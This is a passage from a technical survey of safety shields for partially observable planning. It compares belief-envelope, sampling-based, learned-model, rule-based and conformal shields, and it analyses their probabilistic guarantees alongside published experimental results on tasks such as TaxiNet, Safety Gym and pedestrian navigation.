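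Each step contributes a factor of β for choosing an action that suits the true state and a factor of γ for the action's outcome. The proof multiplies these factors while assuming the agent has been safe so far. This multiplication is sound if the known-state shield permits nothing outside C and the agent can never return to C after leaving it, as when every state outside C counts as Bad.

The bound shrinks quickly with H. For β = 0.95 and γ = 0.99, it is 0.9405^20, or about 0.29, at 20 steps and below 0.05 at 50. Guaranteeing 0.9 over 20 steps would require βγ to be at least 0.995, which no β can achieve when γ = 0.99.

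No proof could improve the bound without further assumptions, because an agent that faces the full permitted risk at every step, independently of the other steps, stays safe with exactly this probability. Risk accumulates over steps here, as under the threshold rule, and a risk budget would address this.

The third assumption also excludes runs in which the shield blocks every action. A real aircraft would still have to act, and the theorem covers this case only if the designer adds a fallback and proves its safety separately.

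### The experiments

Scarbro and Mangal tested the shield on four finite models:

- **TaxiNet** (16 states, 16 observations, 20 steps): an aircraft must stay near the runway centreline. The observation probabilities come from the errors of a real taxiing perception system.
- **Obstacle** (50 states, 3 observations, 25 steps): a robot must avoid obstacles on a grid.
- **CartPole** (82 states, 82 observations, 15 steps): a cart must balance a pole, using a perception model trained for this test.
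- **Refuel** (344 states, 29 observations, 30 steps): a robot on a grid must avoid obstacles and must not run out of fuel. Scarbro and Mangal removed the observations that reveal a crash or an empty tank, because a trained controller could otherwise solve the task almost perfectly.

They compared five shields. The memoryless shield computes a belief from the latest observation alone. The single-belief shield tracks one ordinary belief with estimated observation probabilities. The envelope shield is sound, and the forward-sampling shield approximates it with a sample of beliefs. The fifth is the support-based shield of Carr and colleagues.

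A neural network trained without a shield proposed the actions, and the shield replaced each blocked action with a random permitted one. Each configuration had 200 runs. A run failed if it reached a failure state, got stuck if the shield blocked every action, and otherwise counted as safe. The table covers the case where each run used observation probabilities drawn at random from the intervals. Each entry gives the percentages of failed, stuck and safe runs at the threshold where that shield had the fewest failures.

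| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 8.5 / 91.5 / 0 | 1 / 99 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 0 / 97.5 / 2.5 |
| Support-based | 9 / 91 / 0 | 1 / 99 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | infeasible |
| Single belief | 35.5 / 15.5 / 49 | 16 / 52.5 / 31.5 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 0 / 84 / 16 |
| Forward sampling | 26.5 / 26.5 / 47 | 8.5 / 86 / 5.5 | 0.5 / 0 / 99.5 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
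| Envelope | 25.5 / 21.5 / 53 | 5.5 / 80.5 / 14 | infeasible | infeasible |

In CartPole, one observation nearly identifies the state, so the choice of shield hardly matters. Obstacle has three observations for 50 states, and the shields without probabilities or memory block almost every run. Replacing a single belief with the envelope reduces failures there from 16% to 5.5%, but fewer than half as many runs finish safely.

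The advantage on TaxiNet is less certain. The envelope shield failed in 43.5% of runs at β = 0.85, 25.5% at β = 0.90 and 34% at β = 0.95. A stricter threshold should not cause more failures, so part of this variation is probably chance or an effect of the random replacement actions. Choosing the best threshold after seeing the results favours lucky configurations. At β = 0.95, the single-belief shield failed in 35.5% of runs, close to the envelope shield's 34%. In a separate test with various confidence levels, the lowest failure rates at β = 0.90 under an unfavourable sensor were 27% for the envelope shield and 29.5% for the single-belief shield, but the single-belief shield finished 70% of its runs safely, compared with 53.5% for the envelope shield.

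For the unfavourable sensor, an optimiser searched within the intervals for the fixed observation probabilities that caused the most failures. With the probabilities it found for TaxiNet, the envelope shield failed in 27% of runs in the main experiment, and the single-belief shield failed in 37.5%. The search tried ten candidates in each of ten rounds and tested each one with only five runs, so the true worst-case failure rates may be higher.

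When Scarbro and Mangal instead chose thresholds to maximize the number of runs that finished safely, simpler shields did better. On TaxiNet with randomly drawn probabilities, 63% of runs with the single-belief shield finished safely and 36% failed. On Refuel, 97% of runs with the memoryless shield at β = 0.5 finished safely and 3% failed.

In tests with a simulated TaxiNet sensor, the earlier conformal shield at its safest setting failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%, while the envelope failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%. The conformal shield blocks any action that would be unsafe in at least one state of the latest prediction set, and it uses neither the history nor the probabilities of the states.

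All four models have γ = 1, so the guaranteed probability of safety is β^H. On TaxiNet with β = 0.95 this is 0.36, while 66% of runs did not fail. On Obstacle it is 0.28, while 94% of runs did not fail. The Obstacle result makes the shield look safer than it is, because 81% of runs got stuck and stuck runs have less time to fail.

### Run times and the limits of the envelope

On TaxiNet, one decision took 9.4 microseconds with a single belief, 21 milliseconds with forward sampling and 83 milliseconds with the envelope, which would still allow about 12 decisions per second. Both the number of linear programs and the size of each grow with the number of states. For a box, the projection alone requires 32 programs on TaxiNet, 164 on CartPole and 688 on Refuel. The envelope was impractical on CartPole and Refuel.

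Computing only a worst-case score may scale better. Skurka and colleagues' monitor took 20 milliseconds per risk estimate on a model with 2,161 states and sequences of 12 observations, compared with 1.8 milliseconds for a monitor with point estimates. The models and hardware differ, and a monitor doesn't need to check several actions, so these times are only a rough indication.

In experiments on one model of two robots, monitors with point estimates underestimated the risk for almost half of the observation sequences, while monitors with intervals almost always overestimated it. Most of the underestimates were small, but in a model built to contain very rarely visited regions, some were large enough to make dangerous situations look safe.

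### What forward sampling gives up

The forward-sampling shield keeps up to 500 beliefs. At each step it updates them with 100 sets of observation probabilities chosen randomly from the intervals. It then permits an action if the score is at least β at every belief it has kept.

All the sampled beliefs are possible, but the sample leaves out others. Its lowest score can therefore be above the exact lowest score, but never below it, so the shield can permit an action that it should block. Neither theorem applies. The worst case usually occurs when every observation probability is at one of its limits. With 16 states, a single observation has 65,536 combinations of these limits, and 100 random draws are unlikely to come close to the worst one.

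The sample still helps measure the envelope's error, because the exact lowest score lies between the two results. On TaxiNet the average difference was 0.048 per action, so the envelope understated the lowest score by at most that much on average. This is small compared with the score but almost as large as the 0.05 margin that β = 0.95 leaves. When the sampler kept the observation probabilities fixed during each run, the average difference rose to 0.063. Scarbro and Mangal attribute the increase to the envelope's protection against a sensor that changes from step to step.

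The two methods could also be combined, as derived here. The exact shield would block an action if any sampled belief gives it a score below β, and would permit the action if its envelope score is at least β. A shield could therefore run the sampling test first and update the envelope only when some action passes, provided that it stores the skipped observations and processes them later.

### Intervals and the action risk

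Belief envelopes can also support the original threshold rule, which limits the action risk, through a construction derived in this report. For each hidden state, the designer computes the highest risk of a fallback policy over all observation probabilities in the intervals. These values form an α-vector that is valid for every sensor the intervals allow. The largest belief-weighted average of its entries over the envelope is an upper bound on the minimal risk, and one linear program finds it. To bound the risk of an action, the designer applies the same steps to the policy that takes this action first and then follows the fallback.

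In the crossing example with accuracies between 0.7 and 0.9, lower accuracy always makes the usual fallbacks riskier. Crossing at a lead of two has a worst-case risk of 0.211, up from 0.113 at an accuracy of 0.8. Crossing at a lead of three has a worst-case risk of 0.183, and no policy can do better if the accuracy is 0.7. The smallest threshold at which the agent can begin therefore rises from 0.106 to 0.183.

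Finding a good fallback for all sensors at once is harder than evaluating a given fallback. *Robust Policy Synthesis for Uncertain POMDPs via Convex Optimization* (Suilen, Jansen and colleagues, 2020) searches for such policies by solving a series of convex approximations. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* notes that this method covers only memoryless policies. In the crossing example, a memoryless policy can react only to the latest reading. Its best plan is to look once and then cross, with a worst-case risk of 0.314.

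*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) instead starts from a fixed finite-memory policy and computes how far the observation probabilities can deviate before the policy violates its requirement. In the crossing example, crossing at a lead of two keeps the total risk within 0.12 as long as the accuracy is at least about 0.79. A designer can compare this limit with a confidence interval for the accuracy. With 80 correct readings out of 100, the interval starts at 0.71, below 0.79, so the data do not yet justify this fallback.

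## Can sampling or learned models stand in for proved bounds?

Grids, α-vectors and belief envelopes all work through a list of hidden states. A robot that steers by camera images has far too many states for such a list. Its designer can often simulate the robot, though, or train a neural network to predict what happens next, and a shield can then estimate risk from samples. Three kinds of error can enter the estimate:

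- **Particle error.** The shield represents the belief by a limited number of sampled states.
- **Sampling error.** The shield counts violations in a limited number of simulated runs.
- **Model error.** The simulator or the risk predictor differs from the real environment.

More computation reduces particle error and sampling error but leaves model error unchanged.

### Beliefs made of particles

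A particle is a sampled hidden state, and the share of particles in a state approximates that state's probability. After each action, a basic particle filter samples each particle's next state from the transition probabilities. It then weights each particle by the probability of the observation in its new state and draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights.

Rare states can disappear in the last step. At a lead of three in the crossing example, the hazard is on the less likely side with probability 1/65. If the filter draws 100 particles from this belief, there is a 21% chance that none is on that side. The shield then computes a risk of zero for a crossing whose true risk is 0.015. The hazard never moves, so later readings can't restore the lost state, even if the next ten all contradict the first three. With 500 particles, the chance of losing the state in one draw falls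 to 0.04%. Some filters also add new particles to counter the problem.

A filter can instead keep the weights. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) defines a particle belief MDP, whose states are sets of weighted particles. Each particle moves without regard to the observations, and its weight is the product of the observation probabilities along its path. In the crossing example, this prevents the loss because particles remain on both sides and only their weights change. In larger models, most particles can end up with weights near zero, so the remaining few determine the estimate. Results proved for the particle belief MDP apply to real beliefs only to the extent that the particles represent those beliefs.

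Particles are scarcest deep inside a search tree. The planner POMCP (Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning) builds its tree from simulated runs. As *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (2026) describes, each run starts from a state sampled from the current belief, and the belief at a later history consists of the simulated states, or particles, that reached it. Suppose 1,000 runs in the crossing example all begin with five looks. About 148 of them produce five "left" readings, but only about 12 produce any particular order of three "left" and two "right" readings. With 12 particles, a probability estimate can change only in steps of about 0.08, which is too coarse for a threshold of 0.11.

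### Risk estimated from simulated runs

To estimate a policy's risk, a program simulates the policy m times from belief b and computes the share p̂ of runs that end in a violation. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that p̂ is far from the true risk p:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2mε²).

An error below ε with probability at least 1 − q therefore requires

m ≥ ln(2/q) / (2ε²).

For an estimate within 0.02 at 95% confidence, this formula gives 4,612 runs. An estimate within 0.002 takes about 461,000. The number of runs does not depend on the number of hidden states, which makes the method attractive for large models. Runs that stop after h steps measure only the h-step risk, unless the program counts unfinished runs as violations.

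The estimate is for the policy that the program simulated. If the shield can execute this policy as its fallback, the policy's risk is at least the minimal risk R*(b), so p̂ + ε is an upper bound on R*(b) with the chosen confidence. To bound an action's risk, the program simulates the action followed by the fallback. The fallback must choose its actions from observations alone. The simulator's state includes the hazard's location, and a policy that read this information by mistake would appear to cross without risk.

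In the crossing example, 4,612 runs of the safest policy give an estimate near 0.106 and an upper limit near 0.126. This justifies the first look at δ = 0.15 but not at δ = 0.11, where the estimate is only about 0.004 below the threshold. Even a one-sided Hoeffding bound, which guards only against underestimates, needs about 92,000 runs for this margin, and the estimate would still pass only about half the time. The Clopper–Pearson method needs fewer runs when violations are rare. After 300 runs without a violation, it gives an upper limit of about 0.01 at 95% confidence, while the one-sided Hoeffding limit is 0.07.

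Simulating a fallback policy can justify permitting an action if the estimated risk is low. A high estimate doesn't show that every policy is too dangerous, because the fallback may just be a poor one.

Repeated estimates need stricter confidence levels. A shield that makes 50 decisions, each at 95% confidence, can produce up to 2.5 wrong bounds on average. To keep the chance of any wrong bound to at most 5%, it can set q = 0.001 for each decision, which raises the number of runs to 9,502. The same correction applies if the shield simulates 50 fallback policies and keeps the one with the lowest estimate, because that estimate is more likely than the others to be too low by chance.

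None of these corrections helps with the other two errors. If the particle filter has no particles left for the less likely side of the passage, every simulated crossing succeeds, and even a million runs will give an estimated risk of zero. The simulator can also miss violations that happen between its time steps. *Continuous-Time Gaussian Belief Trees for Motion Planning* (2026) sampled moments between the steps and found that a discrete-time planner systematically broke its own risk limits at those moments.

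### Execution risk and chance constraints

The execution risk of a plan is the probability of a violation if the agent follows that plan. It differs from the action risk R*(b, a), which assumes the agent follows the safest policy after the first action. In the crossing example, the plan to look once and then cross has an execution risk of 0.216, but its first step has an action risk of 0.106.

In a chance-constrained POMDP, the agent seeks the plan with the highest reward among those whose execution risk is at most a limit Δ. This rules out the agent that looks forever, which a threshold on action risk cannot do. We argue here that the limit holds only if the agent carries out the plan. An agent that replans at every step with the full limit of 0.12 can keep adding one more look, as it can under the threshold rule. Carrying a risk budget from step to step prevents this.

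RAO* (Santana, Thiébaux and Williams, 2016) solves such problems for finite models by searching forward from the initial belief. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) describes it as a search that uses admissible bounds on both reward and execution risk and returns an optimal policy within the risk limit. Admissible bounds are optimistic, so the risk bound plays the same role as L. RAO* uses it to discard actions but has to check the rest further.

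*ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) replaces the bounds with a neural network so that planning can handle continuous states and long tasks. The network takes the mean and standard deviation of the belief and outputs an estimate of future reward, suggested actions, and a predicted probability of later failure. To train the failure output, the program simulates many episodes and labels each step by whether a failure occurred then or later. Two beliefs with the same mean and standard deviation can give a dangerous state very different probabilities, but the network predicts the same failure probability for both.

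When the agent has to act, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible futures and concentrates on promising actions. If p is the immediate failure probability of an action and p' the predicted probability of a later failure, the search records

p + c · (1 − p) · p',

where c is a factor that can reduce the weight of later failures. Any c below one makes the risk look smaller, as discounting does. The search averages these values over all its visits to the action. The average includes exploratory moves further down the tree, so it estimates the risk of the search's own mixture of actions.

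The search permits an action if this estimate is within a threshold, which starts at the target Δ and adapts at each belief. If the latest estimate exceeds the threshold, the threshold rises by η(1 − Δ), where η is a step size. Otherwise it falls by ηΔ. With a target of 0.01, it takes 99 falls to undo one rise. The program never uses a threshold below the target or below the lowest risk among the actions it has tried, so some action always passes. In the crossing example with a target of 0.05, a search with exact estimates would have to raise the threshold to at least 0.106 at the start. The agent could then act, but its risk would exceed the target.

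Moss and colleagues tested the planner on three problems. In LightDark, an agent must stop at the right point on a line, and its position readings are most accurate near a light. In another, an aircraft must avoid an intruder, and in the third, an operator must store CO₂ underground without a leak. The table gives the share of 100 runs that failed.

| Planner | LightDark, target 0.01 | Aircraft, target 0.01 | CO₂ storage, target 0.05 |
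|---|---|---|---|
| ConstrainedZero | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| With a fixed threshold | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Tree search without the network | 0.01 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Failure output alone, one step ahead | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The fixed threshold was never looser than the adaptive one, yet it led to far more failures. Moss and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the fixed threshold does not depend on the outcomes of the agent's actions. Another reason may be that their selection formula gives every action a score of zero when none passes the threshold, so the search stops preferring safer actions. The failure output on its own was also unreliable, with an 80% failure rate in LightDark.

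These results are measurements rather than proved bounds. In theory, the adapted threshold converges to the target over time, but Moss and colleagues acknowledge that safety may still deviate when the planner relies on approximations. A hundred runs are also too few to confirm a target of 0.01. Zero failures in 100 runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3% at 95% confidence, and one failure with a rate of up to 4.7%. Confirming the target would take at least 299 runs without a failure.

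### What averaging over observations can hide

A chance constraint limits the average risk over everything the agent might observe. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, object that the average hides how the risk is distributed. Suppose that under one plan the belief gives unsafe states a probability of 0.05 whatever the agent observes, while under another the probability is zero after 90% of observations and 0.5 after the other 10%. Both plans average 0.05, so a chance constraint treats them alike. RAO* reduces the problem by applying the limit again at later beliefs in the tree, but it still averages the risk below each of those beliefs.

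Zhitnikov and Indelman use two limits instead. For a plan of L steps, they require

P(b_i(unsafe) ≤ λ at every step i up to L) ≥ 1 − ε,

where the outer probability is over future observations. The number λ limits the danger at each belief, and ε is the share of futures in which the plan may exceed λ. With λ = 0.05 and ε = 0, the rule accepts the steady plan above and rejects the uneven one. With ε = 0.1 it accepts both.

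The choice of ε matters for two reasons, both derived here. First, the rule puts no limit on the danger inside the excluded share, so with ε = 0.1 it would also accept a plan that certainly fails after 10% of observations. If Bad is absorbing, the total risk by step L can reach 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.05 = 0.145. Second, the rule adds something to an ordinary chance constraint only when violations can go unnoticed. If they are visible, the belief gives Bad a probability of either zero or one, and the rule simply limits the execution risk to ε for any λ below one.

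The two-limit rule also speeds up planning. If the tree contains 100 equally likely observation sequences and ε = 0.1, the planner can discard a plan after the eleventh sequence that breaks the limit, or accept it after the ninetieth that respects it. Neither decision needs a further check, whereas RAO*'s pruning does. In simulations, Zhitnikov and Indelman's algorithms ran much faster than a chance-constrained baseline with the same collision performance.

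Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024) later apply the idea inside Monte Carlo tree search in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*. Their planner prunes dangerous actions from the tree and removes those actions' contribution from the stored values and visit counts. Without this correction, actions that the agent will never take could raise or lower a belief's estimated value. The planner can stop at any time and return an action that is safe with respect to the tree built so far. This guarantee covers only the observations and particles that the search has sampled, so it doesn't account for dangers absent from the sample. They also prove that a version of the algorithm converges in probability at an exponential rate.

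They criticise ConstrainedZero on similar grounds. Its network learns from simulated data, so its error in the real environment is unknown. Even with a perfect simulator, it is unclear how large the network would have to be to predict failures without error.

### Shields that imagine the future in a learned model

When no simulator exists, a shield can use a learned model instead. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) uses the learning system DreamerV3 to train a world model, a neural network that predicts what the agent will experience. The world model compresses the history of images and actions into a latent state, a list of numbers that takes the place of the belief. From a latent state, it can generate possible futures without producing images.

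Before each action, the shield works as follows:

1. Generate m futures of n steps each, in which the agent follows its own task policy.
2. Use a learned cost predictor to decide which futures contain a violation.
3. If the share of safe futures is at least 1 − Δ + ε, execute the agent's action.
4. Otherwise, execute an action from a backup policy, which the program has trained to avoid violations.

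In step 3, the shield estimates the execution risk of the agent's current policy over n steps, but not the backup policy's risk. Goodall and Belardinelli state that the backup policy keeps the agent safe, assuming its training has converged. Simulating the backup policy would give a statistical upper bound on the minimal risk, up to the error of the model.

With access to the true dynamics, the required number of futures is the Hoeffding number, 4,612 for ε = 0.02 at 95% confidence. For a learned model, Goodall and Belardinelli prove that

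m ≥ (2/ε²) · ln(2/q)

futures are enough, about 18,400 in this case. The theorem requires the learned model to be close to the truth in every state. Closeness here means that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, is at most ε²/(2n²) for each step.

The factor of four comes from splitting the permitted error ε equally between the model and sampling. By Pinsker's inequality, the condition on the divergence keeps the model within ε/(2n) of the true distribution in total variation at each step, which adds up to at most ε/2 over n steps. That leaves ε/2 for sampling, and halving the sampling error takes four times as many runs.

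The condition is very demanding. With ε = 0.02 and n = 15, the divergence must be at most 0.0000009. If a learned model of the crossing example had an accident probability of 0.019 for a look instead of 0.020, the divergence would be about 30 times the limit. Goodall and Belardinelli call the assumption quite strong and say it may hold only once the agent has explored the whole state space sufficiently. They suggest that accuracy in the states that matter for safety may be enough in practice.

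Partial observability adds the assumption that the latent state contains everything in the history that bears on the hidden state. Under this assumption, a further theorem shows that the divergence between true and learned predictions of the hidden state is no larger than the corresponding divergence for the next latent state. DreamerV3 is trained to reduce a divergence of this kind, between the latent state it predicts and the one it computes after receiving the next image.

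Low training error does not establish the condition, for two reasons derived here. First, training averages the error over the situations the agent has visited, while the theorem needs a bound on the error in every state. Second, both latent states in the comparison come from the same network, so if the network has learned to ignore a small obstacle in the image, its prediction and its later encoding can agree perfectly while both omit the obstacle.

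The experiments used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a vehicle must reach goals and avoid hazards, here with camera images as input. At first the agent repeatedly headed for a hazard and the shield repeatedly braked. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore also trained the agent to avoid violations, using three penalty methods. The baseline is an unshielded DreamerV3 agent whose penalty for violations adapts during training. The table gives the range over the three shielded variants, each averaged over five training runs.

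| Task and training length | Violations, shielded | Violations, baseline | Reward, shielded | Reward, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, 1 million frames | 9,354–13,937 | 24,996 | 17.3–18.2 | 19.2 |
| PointGoal2, 1.5 million frames | 29,720–30,839 | 52,157 | 9.2–10.6 | 15.8 |
| CarGoal1, 1 million frames | 11,423–14,500 | 28,639 | 5.9–8.9 | 11.2 |
| PointGoal1, 10 million frames | 17,049–19,039 | 46,153 | 16.6–19.5 | 19.7 |

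The shielded agents committed 41% to 63% fewer violations than the baseline, but they still committed thousands. Many of these probably occurred early in training, when the world model was inaccurate and the theorem did not apply. The comparison also does not isolate the shield's contribution, because the shielded agents learned with different penalties from the baseline. In the longest test, the simplest penalty became unstable, and Goodall and Belardinelli leave the convergence of the other two for further work.

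### Expert rules inside a Monte Carlo planner

A shield can also work inside the planner and remove actions before the search evaluates them. Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2021), in *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*, build such a shield for POMCP from a template written by an expert, such as "open the right door only if the probability of treasure behind it is at least x". The expert can also require, for instance, that x be above 0.9. A solver then chooses x so that the rule agrees with as many of the planner's recorded decisions as possible.

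During the run, the shield permits an action if the current belief satisfies its rule or is less than 0.1 in Hellinger distance from one of 1,000 stored beliefs that satisfy the rule. (Hellinger distance measures how much two probability distributions differ, on a scale from zero to one.) If no action passes, the agent takes a safe default action chosen by the designer.

The tolerance can weaken a rule considerably. With two states and a stored belief of 0.9 in the safe one, it allows any belief in that state above about 0.80, so an immediate risk limit of 0.10 becomes almost 0.20.

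To test whether the shield could correct a faulty planner, Mazzi and colleagues deliberately gave POMCP the wrong range of possible rewards, a setting that controls how long it keeps exploring alternatives. In the tiger problem, the worst setting lowered the average return from 3.70 to −4.17, and the shield restored it to 3.70 with 647 interventions. The shield's rules came from recordings that contained the faulty planner's mistakes, but the expert's template kept most of those mistakes out of the rules.

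In a second test, a robot had to drive fast along a partly obstructed path. The shield helped even with the correct setting, raising the return from 24.7 to 26.0. It intervened only seven times in about 3,500 steps, blocking decisions for which the planner had not simulated enough to detect the danger. With the worst setting, the improvement was not statistically significant.

Mazzi and colleagues measured reward in their tests, which includes penalties for collisions, but did not prove a bound on the probability of a violation. Their shield also restricts only the first action of each simulation, so deeper in the tree the search can include actions that the shield would later block. Zhitnikov and Indelman point out that this kind of planning can lead to worse decisions, because the simulated future differs from the agent's actual one.

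### Conformal shields among moving agents

Conformal methods measure how wrong a predictor has been and add a matching safety margin. They need no model of the predictor's errors, but their guarantees hold only on average. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) aims for a success probability of at least 1 − α over planning problems drawn from one distribution. With α = 0.05, a robot could meet this requirement and still fail every time in one kind of environment that makes up 5% of the problems.

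Sheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, average over time. Their robot must keep its distance from pedestrians whose movements a neural network predicts up to three steps ahead. At each step, the shield does the following:

1. Compare recent predictions with where the pedestrians actually went, and choose a radius that would have covered about 95% of the errors. Enlarge the radius when predictions miss too often.
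2. Mark every robot position as unsafe if it is too close to a pedestrian's predicted position, once the radius is added to the required distance.
3. Work backwards from the last predicted step to find the belief supports from which the robot can avoid all marked positions.
4. During POMCP's simulations, remove any action that leads to a set of particles outside these supports.

In the worked example, the radius is 0.736 for predictions one step ahead and 1.329 for two steps ahead. The shield requires certainty about the robot's own position and allows a 5% error rate only for the pedestrians' positions.

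The theorem guarantees that, in the long run, the robot keeps a safe distance at least 95% of the time on average. This guarantee, like a separate risk limit at each step, is much weaker than a 5% limit on the risk of ever violating the constraint.

The guarantee also takes a long time to become informative. After T steps, the proof allows an additional shortfall of (λ_0 + α)/(Tα), where α is the adaptation's learning rate and λ_0 is its starting value. With the published learning rate of 0.0008 and a starting value of 0.05, the shortfall is 63.5/T. After 100 steps, the guaranteed share of safe time is only about 32%, and the shortfall takes 6,350 steps to fall to 0.01.

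The proof also assumes that the robot always has a permitted action, but avoiding danger for three predicted steps does not ensure that such an action exists after the predictions change. The particles may also miss a position that the robot could be in. Because fewer positions are easier to keep safe, a missing particle can only make the shield more permissive.

The tests used recorded pedestrian movements from three datasets, with 100 runs per setting. The table gives the share of time at a safe distance for the largest crowd in each dataset.

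| Dataset and number of pedestrians | No shield | Shield without margins | Shield with conformal margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH, 65 | 0.872 | 0.943 | 0.967 |
| Hotel, 55 | 0.921 | 0.957 | 0.982 |
| GC, 200 | 0.895 | 0.931 | 0.951 |

The conformal shield reached the 95% target in all nine settings that Sheng and colleagues tested. Most of the improvement came from shielding itself, and the margins added 2 to 2.5 percentage points in three of the settings. The shield increased planning time from 0.28 to 0.35 seconds per step. In the largest crowd, the robot took 74 seconds to reach its destination instead of 40.
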